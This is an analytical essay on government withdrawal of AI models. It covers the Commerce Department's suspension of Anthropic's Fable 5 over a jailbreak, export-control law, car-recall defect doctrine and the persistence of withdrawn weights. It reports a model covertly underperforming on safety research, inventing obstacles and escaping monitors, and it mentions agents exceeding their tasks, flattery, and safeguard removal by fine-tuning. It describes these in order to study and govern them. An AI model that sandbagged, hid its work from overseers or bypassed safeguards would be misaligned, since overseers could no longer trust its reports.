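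Senior White House officials described the order as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them. Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

Anthropic described the same finding as narrow and minor. It said the flaws in the demonstration were simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks were unavoidable, and it warned that recalling models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

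Anthropic later tested this claim on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask. Anthropic had given her the report, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who spoke to technical staff involved in the dispute, also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models.

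The evidence therefore favors Anthropic on what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5. But it doesn't fully address the government's worry, which was also about what other people might get out of it. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none was as capable as Mythos. A small hole in the filter matters more when the model behind it is more dangerous. However, thousands of hours of testing had turned up no large hole.

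Sacks was right that Anthropic kept the model on the market after officials asked it to act. The other option he gave, fixing the bypass, wasn't realistic that afternoon, since it took Anthropic until the end of June to train a better filter and get Fable 5 back online. In the 90 minutes it says it had, the company could only have withdrawn the model or refused.

The letter did not make clear what the government feared. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but he did not describe the jailbreak or any evidence. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said that officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

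### The "is informed" letter

Export control law requires companies to get a license before sending certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. Most of these controls are published rules that apply to everyone. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also write privately to one company to say that a particular export now needs a license. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without public comment, and that BIS had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

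Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The law firm found no precedent for using this regulation against every foreign person worldwide.

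The order also applied to foreign nationals living in the United States because, under the "deemed export" rule, giving them controlled technology counts as exporting it to their home countries. Commerce had therefore barred some Anthropic staff from the model they were supposed to fix.

BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export license applications, so an application to export one machine tool may get a more thorough review than the letter that forced Anthropic to suspend its newest product.

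### Whether using a model is an export

When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, only text crosses the border, while the weights stay on the servers. The order is lawful only if this exchange counts as an export of the model.

BIS had long taken the opposite view of similar services. Mayer Brown noted that BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cited a 2016 rule in which BIS said that potential access to technology is not a "release" of it, because the technology itself remains hidden. The deemed export rule leaves out machine-readable object code, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January the House passed the Remote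 Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which would hardly have been necessary if BIS already had that power.

Commerce's best argument is that an answer from Fable 5 could itself be a controlled export if it gave a foreign user certain technical information. Rozenshtein pointed out that export law defines technology broadly enough to cover information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as hacking software. Most of Fable 5's answers contain no such information, though, and Lutnick's letter controlled the whole model. On this theory, a blanket ban would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

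Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a foreign laboratory collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. The laboratory could gain much of the original model's ability this way without access to its weights. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this argument unconvincing because the law already tolerates a similar risk with object code.

Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground." Commerce seems to have had the weaker case on remote access, but no judge ruled on the question.

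The one known challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, which sued on June 23 in federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to vacate the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Legion also said that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, according to Thubron, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. It dropped the suit after the models came back. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency could cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process," as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A suspension of three weeks or less will usually end before a court can rule on it, so Commerce could use the same theory again.

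Export law would be much harder to use against an open-weight model. It applies more naturally to weights than to a chat service, since the weights are the technology itself, but it exempts software that its maker has already distributed widely. Reddie (2026) noted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models had so far avoided export restrictions.

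### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods.

On June 26 Lutnick lifted the restriction on Anthropic's foreign employees and allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organizations, but Fable 5 remained barred. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time."

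Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

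The technical remedy was a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and tells users when it blocks a request, which then goes to the weaker Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Within days, some users complained that coding tasks had become more restricted and that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic said it would work on distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests.

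Every user got the fix at the same moment, as with Waymo's software recalls. But officials reportedly first demanded a model that nobody could jailbreak, and they settled for one that resists a particular jailbreak almost all the time. They never published a test for when a model could return, so the next developer cannot know which of these standards it would have to meet.

### What the suspension cost

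Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies can have built much on it. Even so, American customers lost the model although Lutnick had not barred them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might be using Fable 5 without realizing it, for instance through software that automatically switches to the newest model. The firm's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to trace every tool that sent requests to either model and reroute it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which must have limited the disruption.

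Cyber defenders had more to lose. The jailbreak concerned Fable 5's filters, but organizations using Mythos 5 to protect their own systems also lost access. The government was separately worried about who was getting Mythos, and the June 26 list seems to reflect that. But for the two weeks before the list, the order also kept vetted American defenders from using the model. On June 30, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for overseas partners.

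Nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed an open letter, organized by Stamos, asking the administration to reverse the order. The signers argued that it had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it," as quoted in The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), experts worried that developers would remove models' ability to find flaws, which defenders need as much as attackers do. Neither article identifies a break-in that happened because a defender lacked Mythos 5, though three weeks is a short time to find one.

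Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own.

### The testers and the people who gave the order

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models, but the order came through BIS. At the July hearing, Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said that it rested on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged to CAISI. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, over which the government had shut the model down, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

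Hoefer argued in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) that the government could already assess models but had no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. Four House members, two from each party, made a similar complaint on June 18 in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked Lutnick who had prepared the technical evaluation, whether other models had the same ability, and what would get the restriction lifted. They also asked whether he had skipped the notice and interagency steps that the 2018 act requires before the government names an emerging technology. One of the four was Jay Obernolte, whose draft bill relies on CAISI to license auditors.

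The order also affected companies that had not received it. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and did not release them widely until July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not quite the best process. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path in Trump's June executive order. Axios quoted a person familiar with the matter who called the result "a de-facto licensing regime," although the executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

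### Whether either side wants a law

Even before the letter arrived, Anthropic had backed a statutory power to stop releases. In an essay that June, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds its risks unacceptable, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." In its statement on the night of the suspension, the company repeated the point and called for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." On June 30 it asked for rules "codified in strong regulation" that would apply equally to all leading developers. In the same announcement, it proposed a voluntary industry standard and a shared scale of jailbreak severity, which it presented as a basis for regulation.

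The administration's support is much weaker. Kessler said he expected the government to write more rules on the release of leading models, but he cited the voluntary June order as the current framework and doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security." Lutnick's letters refer to protocols and standards worked out with Anthropic, a private settlement that he can revise. Bills introduced since then would put a shutdown power into law, but none of Lutnick, Sacks and Kessler publicly asked Congress for one during the dispute.

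This kind of arrangement depends heavily on how well a company gets on with the officials in charge. In September, Lutnick said that Anthropic was "back on the right side," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). A month later, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could still reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

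## What counts as a defect in a general-purpose model

Officials who take a product off the market usually have to say what is wrong with it, but Lutnick barely did in his letter. American car law has a more developed account of what counts as a defect, because General Motors spent much of the 1970s and 1980s litigating the question.

### The broken truck wheels

The Vehicle Safety Act defines a defect circularly, as including "any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials." A recall also requires an unreasonable risk to safety. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, partly clarified the term "defect" in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as the wheels case.

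In the early 1960s GM sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with a three-piece wheel that sometimes broke on the road. Many owners had mounted campers on their trucks, and GM blamed the failures on overloading. It argued that only failures within the weight limits in the owner's manual should count. The government's lawyers argued that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever the cause. The court rejected both positions. It held that a vehicle is defective if it is subject to "a significant number of failures in normal operation," and that normal operation includes misuse the maker should expect. Failures caused by gross abuse do not count, but the maker has to prove the abuse. An example would be loading these trucks to 12,000 pounds, about twice their rating.

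The number of failures can be small, but it has to be more than trivial, and courts weigh it against how often similar parts fail and how much safety depends on the part. In the government's case against GM over truck wheels, owners had sworn to 436 broken wheels, and a statistician projected that the government could have documented 1,503. That was under 0.2 percent of the 810,000 wheels GM had installed. The court thought this was ordinarily enough to shift the burden to GM, but it sent the case back for trial because some owners had loaded their trucks very heavily. The government did not have to explain why the wheels broke.

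Much of this reasoning would suit an AI regulator. A developer's usage policy forbids hacking much as GM's manual forbade overloading, and the manual did not excuse GM, whose own lawyer had said that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion." Developers also know about jailbreaks, and Anthropic wrote in June that it is probably impossible to make any model fully immune to them. A court could therefore treat a jailbreak that anyone can copy from a forum as expected misuse, and one that takes a specialist team months of work as the equivalent of the 12,000-pound load. But a jailbreaker wants the harmful answer, whereas truck owners do not want their wheels to break, and the GM court was not considering people who misuse a product to hurt others.

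The court also noted that a part could be defective in police cars but acceptable in family cars, because police drive differently. By the same reasoning, a model with few safeguards could be defective for the general public but acceptable for vetted security teams.

### The skidding X-cars

The government relied on the wheels case when it sued GM over its 1980 X-cars, a family of compact cars, and lost. NHTSA believed the rear wheels locked too early in braking and sent the cars into a spin. It had more than 4,000 complaints, and GM's own documents showed that test drivers had reported the problem before the cars went on sale. After a trial of 113 court days, the judge ruled for GM, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988).

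A broken wheel is a failure, but any car will skid if the driver brakes hard enough on a wet road. NHTSA therefore had to show that X-cars skidded when a sound car would not have, and the court found that drivers could not judge the difference. GM and NHTSA tested 302 X-cars and 528 comparable cars. The X-cars braked as well as the others or better, and no test reproduced the skids that drivers had described. GM could also attribute the complaints to publicity. NHTSA had given television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, which about 53 million people saw, and more complaints arrived in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, NHTSA later closed three other investigations because they resembled a case it had lost on appeal, probably this one.

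The court said that complaints alone might prove a defect in another case, and that NHTSA does not have to supply an engineering explanation, though a judge may consider the lack of one. Not needing an explanation would help an AI regulator, because even developers often cannot explain their models' behavior. Unlike NHTSA, the regulator could also send the same request to a model and its rivals thousands of times and compare the answers.

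A regulator seeking a recall would still have to show that the model's failures were dangerous. Courts presume an unreasonable risk when a car defect makes the driver lose control, as the trial judge noted in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987). No court has yet settled on an equivalent presumption for AI models.

### One harmful answer in a million

Suppose a hosted model handles a billion requests a day and gives a seriously harmful answer to one in a million. These numbers are invented, but they show how hard it is to apply the wheels test. The model gives a thousand harmful answers a day, or 365,000 a year. Its failure rate is 0.0001 percent, far below that of GM's wheels, yet it produces hundreds of times more failures in one year than the government counted for the wheels in total.

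If the number of failures determines whether a model is defective, every popular model is defective. A less popular model could fail more often per request and still look better, since a hundred harmful answers per million requests is only a hundred a day for a model that gets a million requests a day. If the failure rate determines it, a developer can improve its record by attracting more people who want recipes, without preventing any harmful answers.

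The rate also doesn't show how harmful answers are distributed among users. A thousand people might each get one by accident, or one person with a reliable jailbreak might get all thousand. A low rate also may not stop a persistent user. If every attempt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who sent the same forbidden request a million times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one.

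The severity of failures matters more than their number or rate. Suppose an update cuts a model's harmful answers from 1,000 a day to 100, but raises the number that contain usable instructions for a weapon from one to ten. The model fails less often, but its worst failures are ten times as common. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, found a defense that improved the headline number but made the worst cases worse. Another defense looked perfect only because the test checked for one kind of email, while the attack reached the same goal through a different tool.

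Newer tests grade how much a model's answers could contribute to harm. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares ordinary requests with jailbroken versions of them in eleven hazard categories, and scores how far each answer legitimizes harm and how far it enables harm. For hacking, *CyberDualEval* (2026) uses a four-level scale to score how much work an attacker would still have to do after receiving a correct answer.

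### Jailbreaks

The number of jailbreaks that work on a model is not a much better measure of defects than the number of harmful answers it gives. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks, found that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. By this measure Fable 5, the model Commerce suspended, was the best protected of the three, although Hall warned that 11 was a minimum because the suspension had cut the testing short.

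People can also disagree about whether a bypass is a failure, as they did about skidding. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read the report on Fable 5, told The Atlantic that it showed "the model working as intended" for defense (quoted in Willison 2026).

A regulator would have a stronger case if it compared a model with similar products, which the wheels case allows and the X-cars case made almost essential. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models, measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, while Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defenses that some developers already use, so a company could hardly call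 it unachievable.

Comparing a model with its rivals is less useful when the whole industry is weak. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. A rival that took seven hours to break would have compared well with GPT-5.5 but still been unsafe.

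The developer of a hosted model can usually fix a jailbreak by retraining the model's filters, without withdrawing the model. But the fix can also block legitimate requests. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In July Anthropic said it expected to keep blocking much of the ordinary work of security professionals, such as testing a client's defenses by attacking them, until it had better ways to confirm who was asking.

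Developers also decide how quickly to make the fix. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and his coauthors complained that developers dispute how severe a reported jailbreak is, set their own timetables and do not guarantee that they will act. Car manufacturers have much less freedom under the law.

### Dangerous abilities that work as built

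A model that is very good at finding software flaws is not malfunctioning, and defect law is poorly suited to products that work. NHTSA, for example, does not recall sports cars for being fast. Ephedra is a closer comparison, because the capsules had the usual effects of ephedrine and the FDA had to weigh their risk against a little weight loss. With a model like Mythos 5, the same ability that helps attackers also helps defenders find and repair their own flaws, so the risks and benefits are much closer than they were for ephedra.

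A regulator would have to rely on test results to find defects in a general-purpose model, so it could act before anyone was hurt. Leading developers already set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks and promise extra safeguards once a model crosses one, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body. A regulator could likewise treat a dangerous capability without matching safeguards as the defect.

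It would need to write clearer thresholds, though. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' frameworks, found the commitments so vague that outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had kept them. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

Restricting a model's use works better than repairing the model for this kind of danger. A developer would struggle to remove a model's hacking skill without harming its programming ability, but it can filter requests or admit only vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. These measures depend on the developer controlling where the model runs. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the filter and retrain the model to stop refusing, so the regulator has to judge an open-weight model's hacking skill as if the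 model had no safeguards.

### Harm that nobody asked for

The closest match to a broken wheel is a model that misbehaves when used properly. A developer could not blame GPT-4o's flattery, or an agent's breaking into outside computers during its task, on gross abuse by the user.

A model that covertly does poor work is a stranger example. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about its model GPT-6 Astra. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched programming tasks, it completed about 10 percent of graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16 percent when OpenAI presented it as research on making models more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed almost no difference.

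Users would have had the same trouble as the X-car drivers, because someone who receives bad work cannot tell whether the model held back or found the task hard. GPT-6 Astra left most items undone under both task descriptions, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior too. The matched tasks exposed it because only the description changed. NHTSA could never arrange such a controlled comparison for skids.

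The harm is harder to identify. The drop accompanied the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI said that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right, so the fault was mostly the concealment. A failed research task does not injure anyone and would probably not meet a test based on accidents, but a company that relied on the results could wrongly conclude that its next model was safe.

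OpenAI could fix the flattery quickly by returning to the previous version. It did not find the exact cause of the covert underperformance, which had grown during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Under the wheels case, a regulator would not have to explain the cause, but the developer needs to understand it to make a lasting repair. Until then, a company could use the older model for safety research and accept weaker results.

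Agents that exceed their task may be easier to judge than chatbots, since they leave a record of what they did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* found much higher agreement among judges rating the severity of an agent's actions than earlier work had found among judges rating how far a chatbot's answers complied with harmful requests. The fix can also be narrower than withdrawing the model. A developer can cut off an agent's internet access or require a person to approve risky steps, while ordinary chat continues.

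### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. In January, the European Commission opened a new case against X under the Digital Services Act.

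For unlawful content, existing law sets the standard, so a regulator does not have to decide whether the risk is reasonable. The same is true when a car fails a written safety standard. In many countries a single sexual image of a child is a crime, so the failure rate affects the size of the penalty but not whether there was a violation. The standard is less clear for images of adults, because whether an edit is lawful can depend on whether the person agreed to it, which Grok has no way to check. The rules also differ between countries.

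X first limited Grok's image tool on the network to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make the images, but subscribers still could. Within a week it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. This remedy was more sensible because it targeted the harmful output and left the rest of the chatbot alone, though it also blocked some harmless pictures, such as a swimwear shop's edits of its own models.

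### Absolute and added danger

Regulators can judge a model by its absolute danger, meaning how much harm people could do with it, or by its added danger, meaning how much more harm they could do with it than with tools they already have. The two sides in the Fable 5 dispute talked past each other partly because Sacks argued from absolute danger, whereas Anthropic's tests on weaker models measured added danger. The official who compared Mythos with its rivals also meant added danger, but of the whole model rather than one jailbreak.

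Judging a model by the danger it adds makes sense. Withdrawing a model achieves little if a criminal can switch to an equally useful one the same day, and it takes a tool away from defenders. But small additions accumulate. If each new model made attackers 5 percent more effective than the one before, no single release would look alarming, and after 20 releases attackers would be about 2.65 times as effective. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with those available on a fixed date.

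The most careless developer also sets the baseline, because once one company releases a model without safeguards, its rivals can say the danger is already available elsewhere. Availability is still a matter of degree, though. Instructions scattered across old textbooks are public, but a model that assembles them and answers follow-up questions saves a would-be attacker much of the work.

Judging a model by its absolute danger avoids these problems but doesn't clearly limit which models count as defective. Almost any capable model could help with some serious crime, and so could a search engine. A regulator would need a threshold, such as the House draft's 50 deaths or serious injuries, and would have to estimate how likely the model was to cause that much harm. If officials looked only at raw ability, they might withdraw the model with the best safeguards and leave a slightly weaker one with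 hardly any safeguards on sale.

The better test for a single jailbreak seems to be how much danger it adds beyond what other models already allow, because recalling or withdrawing a model is only worthwhile if it denies attackers something. When a model has abilities that could kill thousands, the fact that another model already has them is a poor excuse, and the better response is to act against both. Neither test suits Grok's undressing of people in photographs. Apps that did this had existed for years, so Grok added little ability, but it let anyone on a huge social network make such a picture and show it to the victim's friends.

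### The jailbreak severity scale

On June 30, the day Lutnick withdrew the controls, Anthropic outlined a scale for jailbreaks that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models.
- Breadth is the number of different attacks it works for.
- Ease of use, which Anthropic calls ease of weaponization, is how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
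- Discoverability is how easily someone could obtain the technique.

The fuller draft that Anthropic published in July adds up the four scores and places each jailbreak on one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They need this discretion because a secret technique that makes a model find one devastating flaw would score nothing for breadth or discoverability.

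The scale measures added danger. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw at that time, when the example assumes nothing else could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell, even though the model's behavior is the same. Based on Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's finding would probably score at or near the bottom of the scale, so Anthropic has proposed a scale that supports its side in the dispute over its model.

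CNAS had suggested different criteria four days before Anthropic. Like Anthropic, it considered how widely a jailbreak works and how many people could obtain it. It added depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for one answer or throughout an agent's long task. Its criterion for what a jailbreak "unlocks" mixes the two baselines, since it covers both how dangerous the content is and whether people could get it elsewhere. CNAS also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency, rather than the developer, to do the grading.

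In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a framework for grading AI jailbreaks, modeled on CVSS, the system security teams use to score software flaws. It grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

Neither Anthropic's draft nor the CNAS paper sets the level of severity at which a model should come off the market. Anthropic promises to start temporary measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against power grids. CNAS lists responses ranging from a patch to cutting off public access and says they should match the risk. Officials could use either scale to judge how serious a jailbreak is, but they would still have to decide what to do about it, and they could not use either scale to grade flattery or unlawful images.

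### The definitions in the EU AI Act

The AI Act does not use the idea of a defective model, but its definitions of "systemic risk" and "high-impact capabilities" partly serve the same purpose. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

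The word "specific" implies some added danger, since a risk that much older models also pose is hard to attribute to the most advanced ones. The comparison is with weaker models, not equally capable rivals, so two leading models with the same hacking skill could both pose a systemic risk, and neither developer could defend itself by pointing to the other.

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A single incident is enough to meet this definition, regardless of how often the system fails.

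The definitions of systemic risk and serious incident cover different candidate defects. A dangerous hacking ability can be a systemic risk before anyone has used it, but it is not an incident. Grok's images fit the definition of systemic risk badly because much weaker image models can make them, but they could well count as a serious incident because they violate people's privacy and dignity. Covertly poor work may fall outside both definitions. Its link to the most advanced capabilities is uncertain, and a developer would probably have no serious incident to report if it discovered the problem in testing, before any of the listed harms had resulted.

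## What remains after a model is withdrawn

Withdrawing a model doesn't undo the effects of its release. Other people may still have copies of its weights or new models built from them. Competitors may have trained their own models on its answers, and users keep everything it wrote for them. Even if none of this remained, competitors would usually match its capabilities within months.

### Copies

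Meta released its LLaMA language models in February 2023 only to researchers it had approved. Within days, the full model was online for anyone to download. In June, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) complained to Meta's chief executive that the model was now available "to anyone, anywhere in the world" (Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

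Unlike most publishers of open models, Meta had a list of the people it had sent the original LLaMA weights to. The list became incomplete as soon as one of them shared the file, because people who downloaded the shared copy didn't give Meta their names. Meta asked some websites to remove links to the files, and in July it offered Llama 2 to almost anyone who wanted it.

Microsoft withdrew a model much faster in April 2024, with a similar result. Its researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required toxicity test, which checks how readily a model produces abusive text. By then several people had downloaded it, and they re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported. A regulator could not expect to act much sooner.

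OctoAI, a company that ran models for paying customers, had put WizardLM-2 on its servers just before Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* shows that the company kept offering the model and ran its own toxicity tests on it. OctoAI listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to replace it with better versions over time, so someone searching the service for the withdrawn model by name could easily have missed it. Missing its test doesn't mean WizardLM-2 would have failed, so the episode is better evidence of how models spread than of how dangerous this one was.

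In August 2024, the company Runway removed the original page for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, nearly two years after the model became public. David Thiel of Stanford University had reported in December 2023 that LAION, a huge index of online pictures used to train the Stable Diffusion models, included links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION's managers cleaned up the index, but this did not change models already trained on it, and Thiel called for the "tainted models" to be withdrawn. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quoted Runway's explanation that the removal was a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained.

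A one-member volunteer account soon offered the same model under nearly the same name. At one point, Hugging Face showed 2.36 million downloads for this copy. The copy had clearly replaced the original, though far fewer than 2.36 million people downloaded it, because software that fetches the file repeatedly adds to the count each time.

Withdrawing a hosted model quickly ends its use sooner, but speed matters much less for open weights once an outsider has downloaded them, because copies can keep circulating. Microsoft withdrew its model within hours and Runway did so after almost two years, yet both models remained easy to find.

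### Derivatives

Many people who download a model change it. Some fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples, such as a few thousand legal questions with good answers. Others merge it with another model of the same design, in the simplest case by averaging each pair of corresponding weights. Others publish compressed versions, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. These derivatives are all new files, so a search for exact copies of the original will not find them.

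Popular models have many derivatives. Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops Qwen, said in April 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 from its models. WizardLM-2 was also a derivative, which Microsoft had fine-tuned from Mixtral 8x22B, a model by the French company Mistral. If Mistral had withdrawn Mixtral that week, WizardLM-2 would have kept working.

Derivatives can also outlast a ban on them. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment companies that it would ban models made to imitate real people. Users had been making pornography of people without their consent. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before removal, which other users spent archiving the models. More than 5,000 of them reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Advance notice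 helps businesses prepare for the loss of a hosted model, but here it gave people time to save the banned models.

Safeguards often do not survive further training. A developer teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, and further training changes those same weights. Researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on only harmless examples could make it refuse less often.

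By 2026 some leading open-weight models had few safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking and on biology with both beneficial and harmful uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its successor, GLM-5.3, had safeguards, but Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to bypass them between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic's comparison calls for some caution because it competes with Z.ai, but SaferAI, which is not a competitor, reached a similar view of GLM-5.2.

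European law would make it hard to pursue derivatives one by one. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Few people who fine-tune models come close to that, so the Commission could not send most of them a withdrawal request.

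### Distillation

Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities using only its answers, even if the model is hosted. Developers train one model, called the student, on the answers of another, called the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that do it with a competitor's model without permission.

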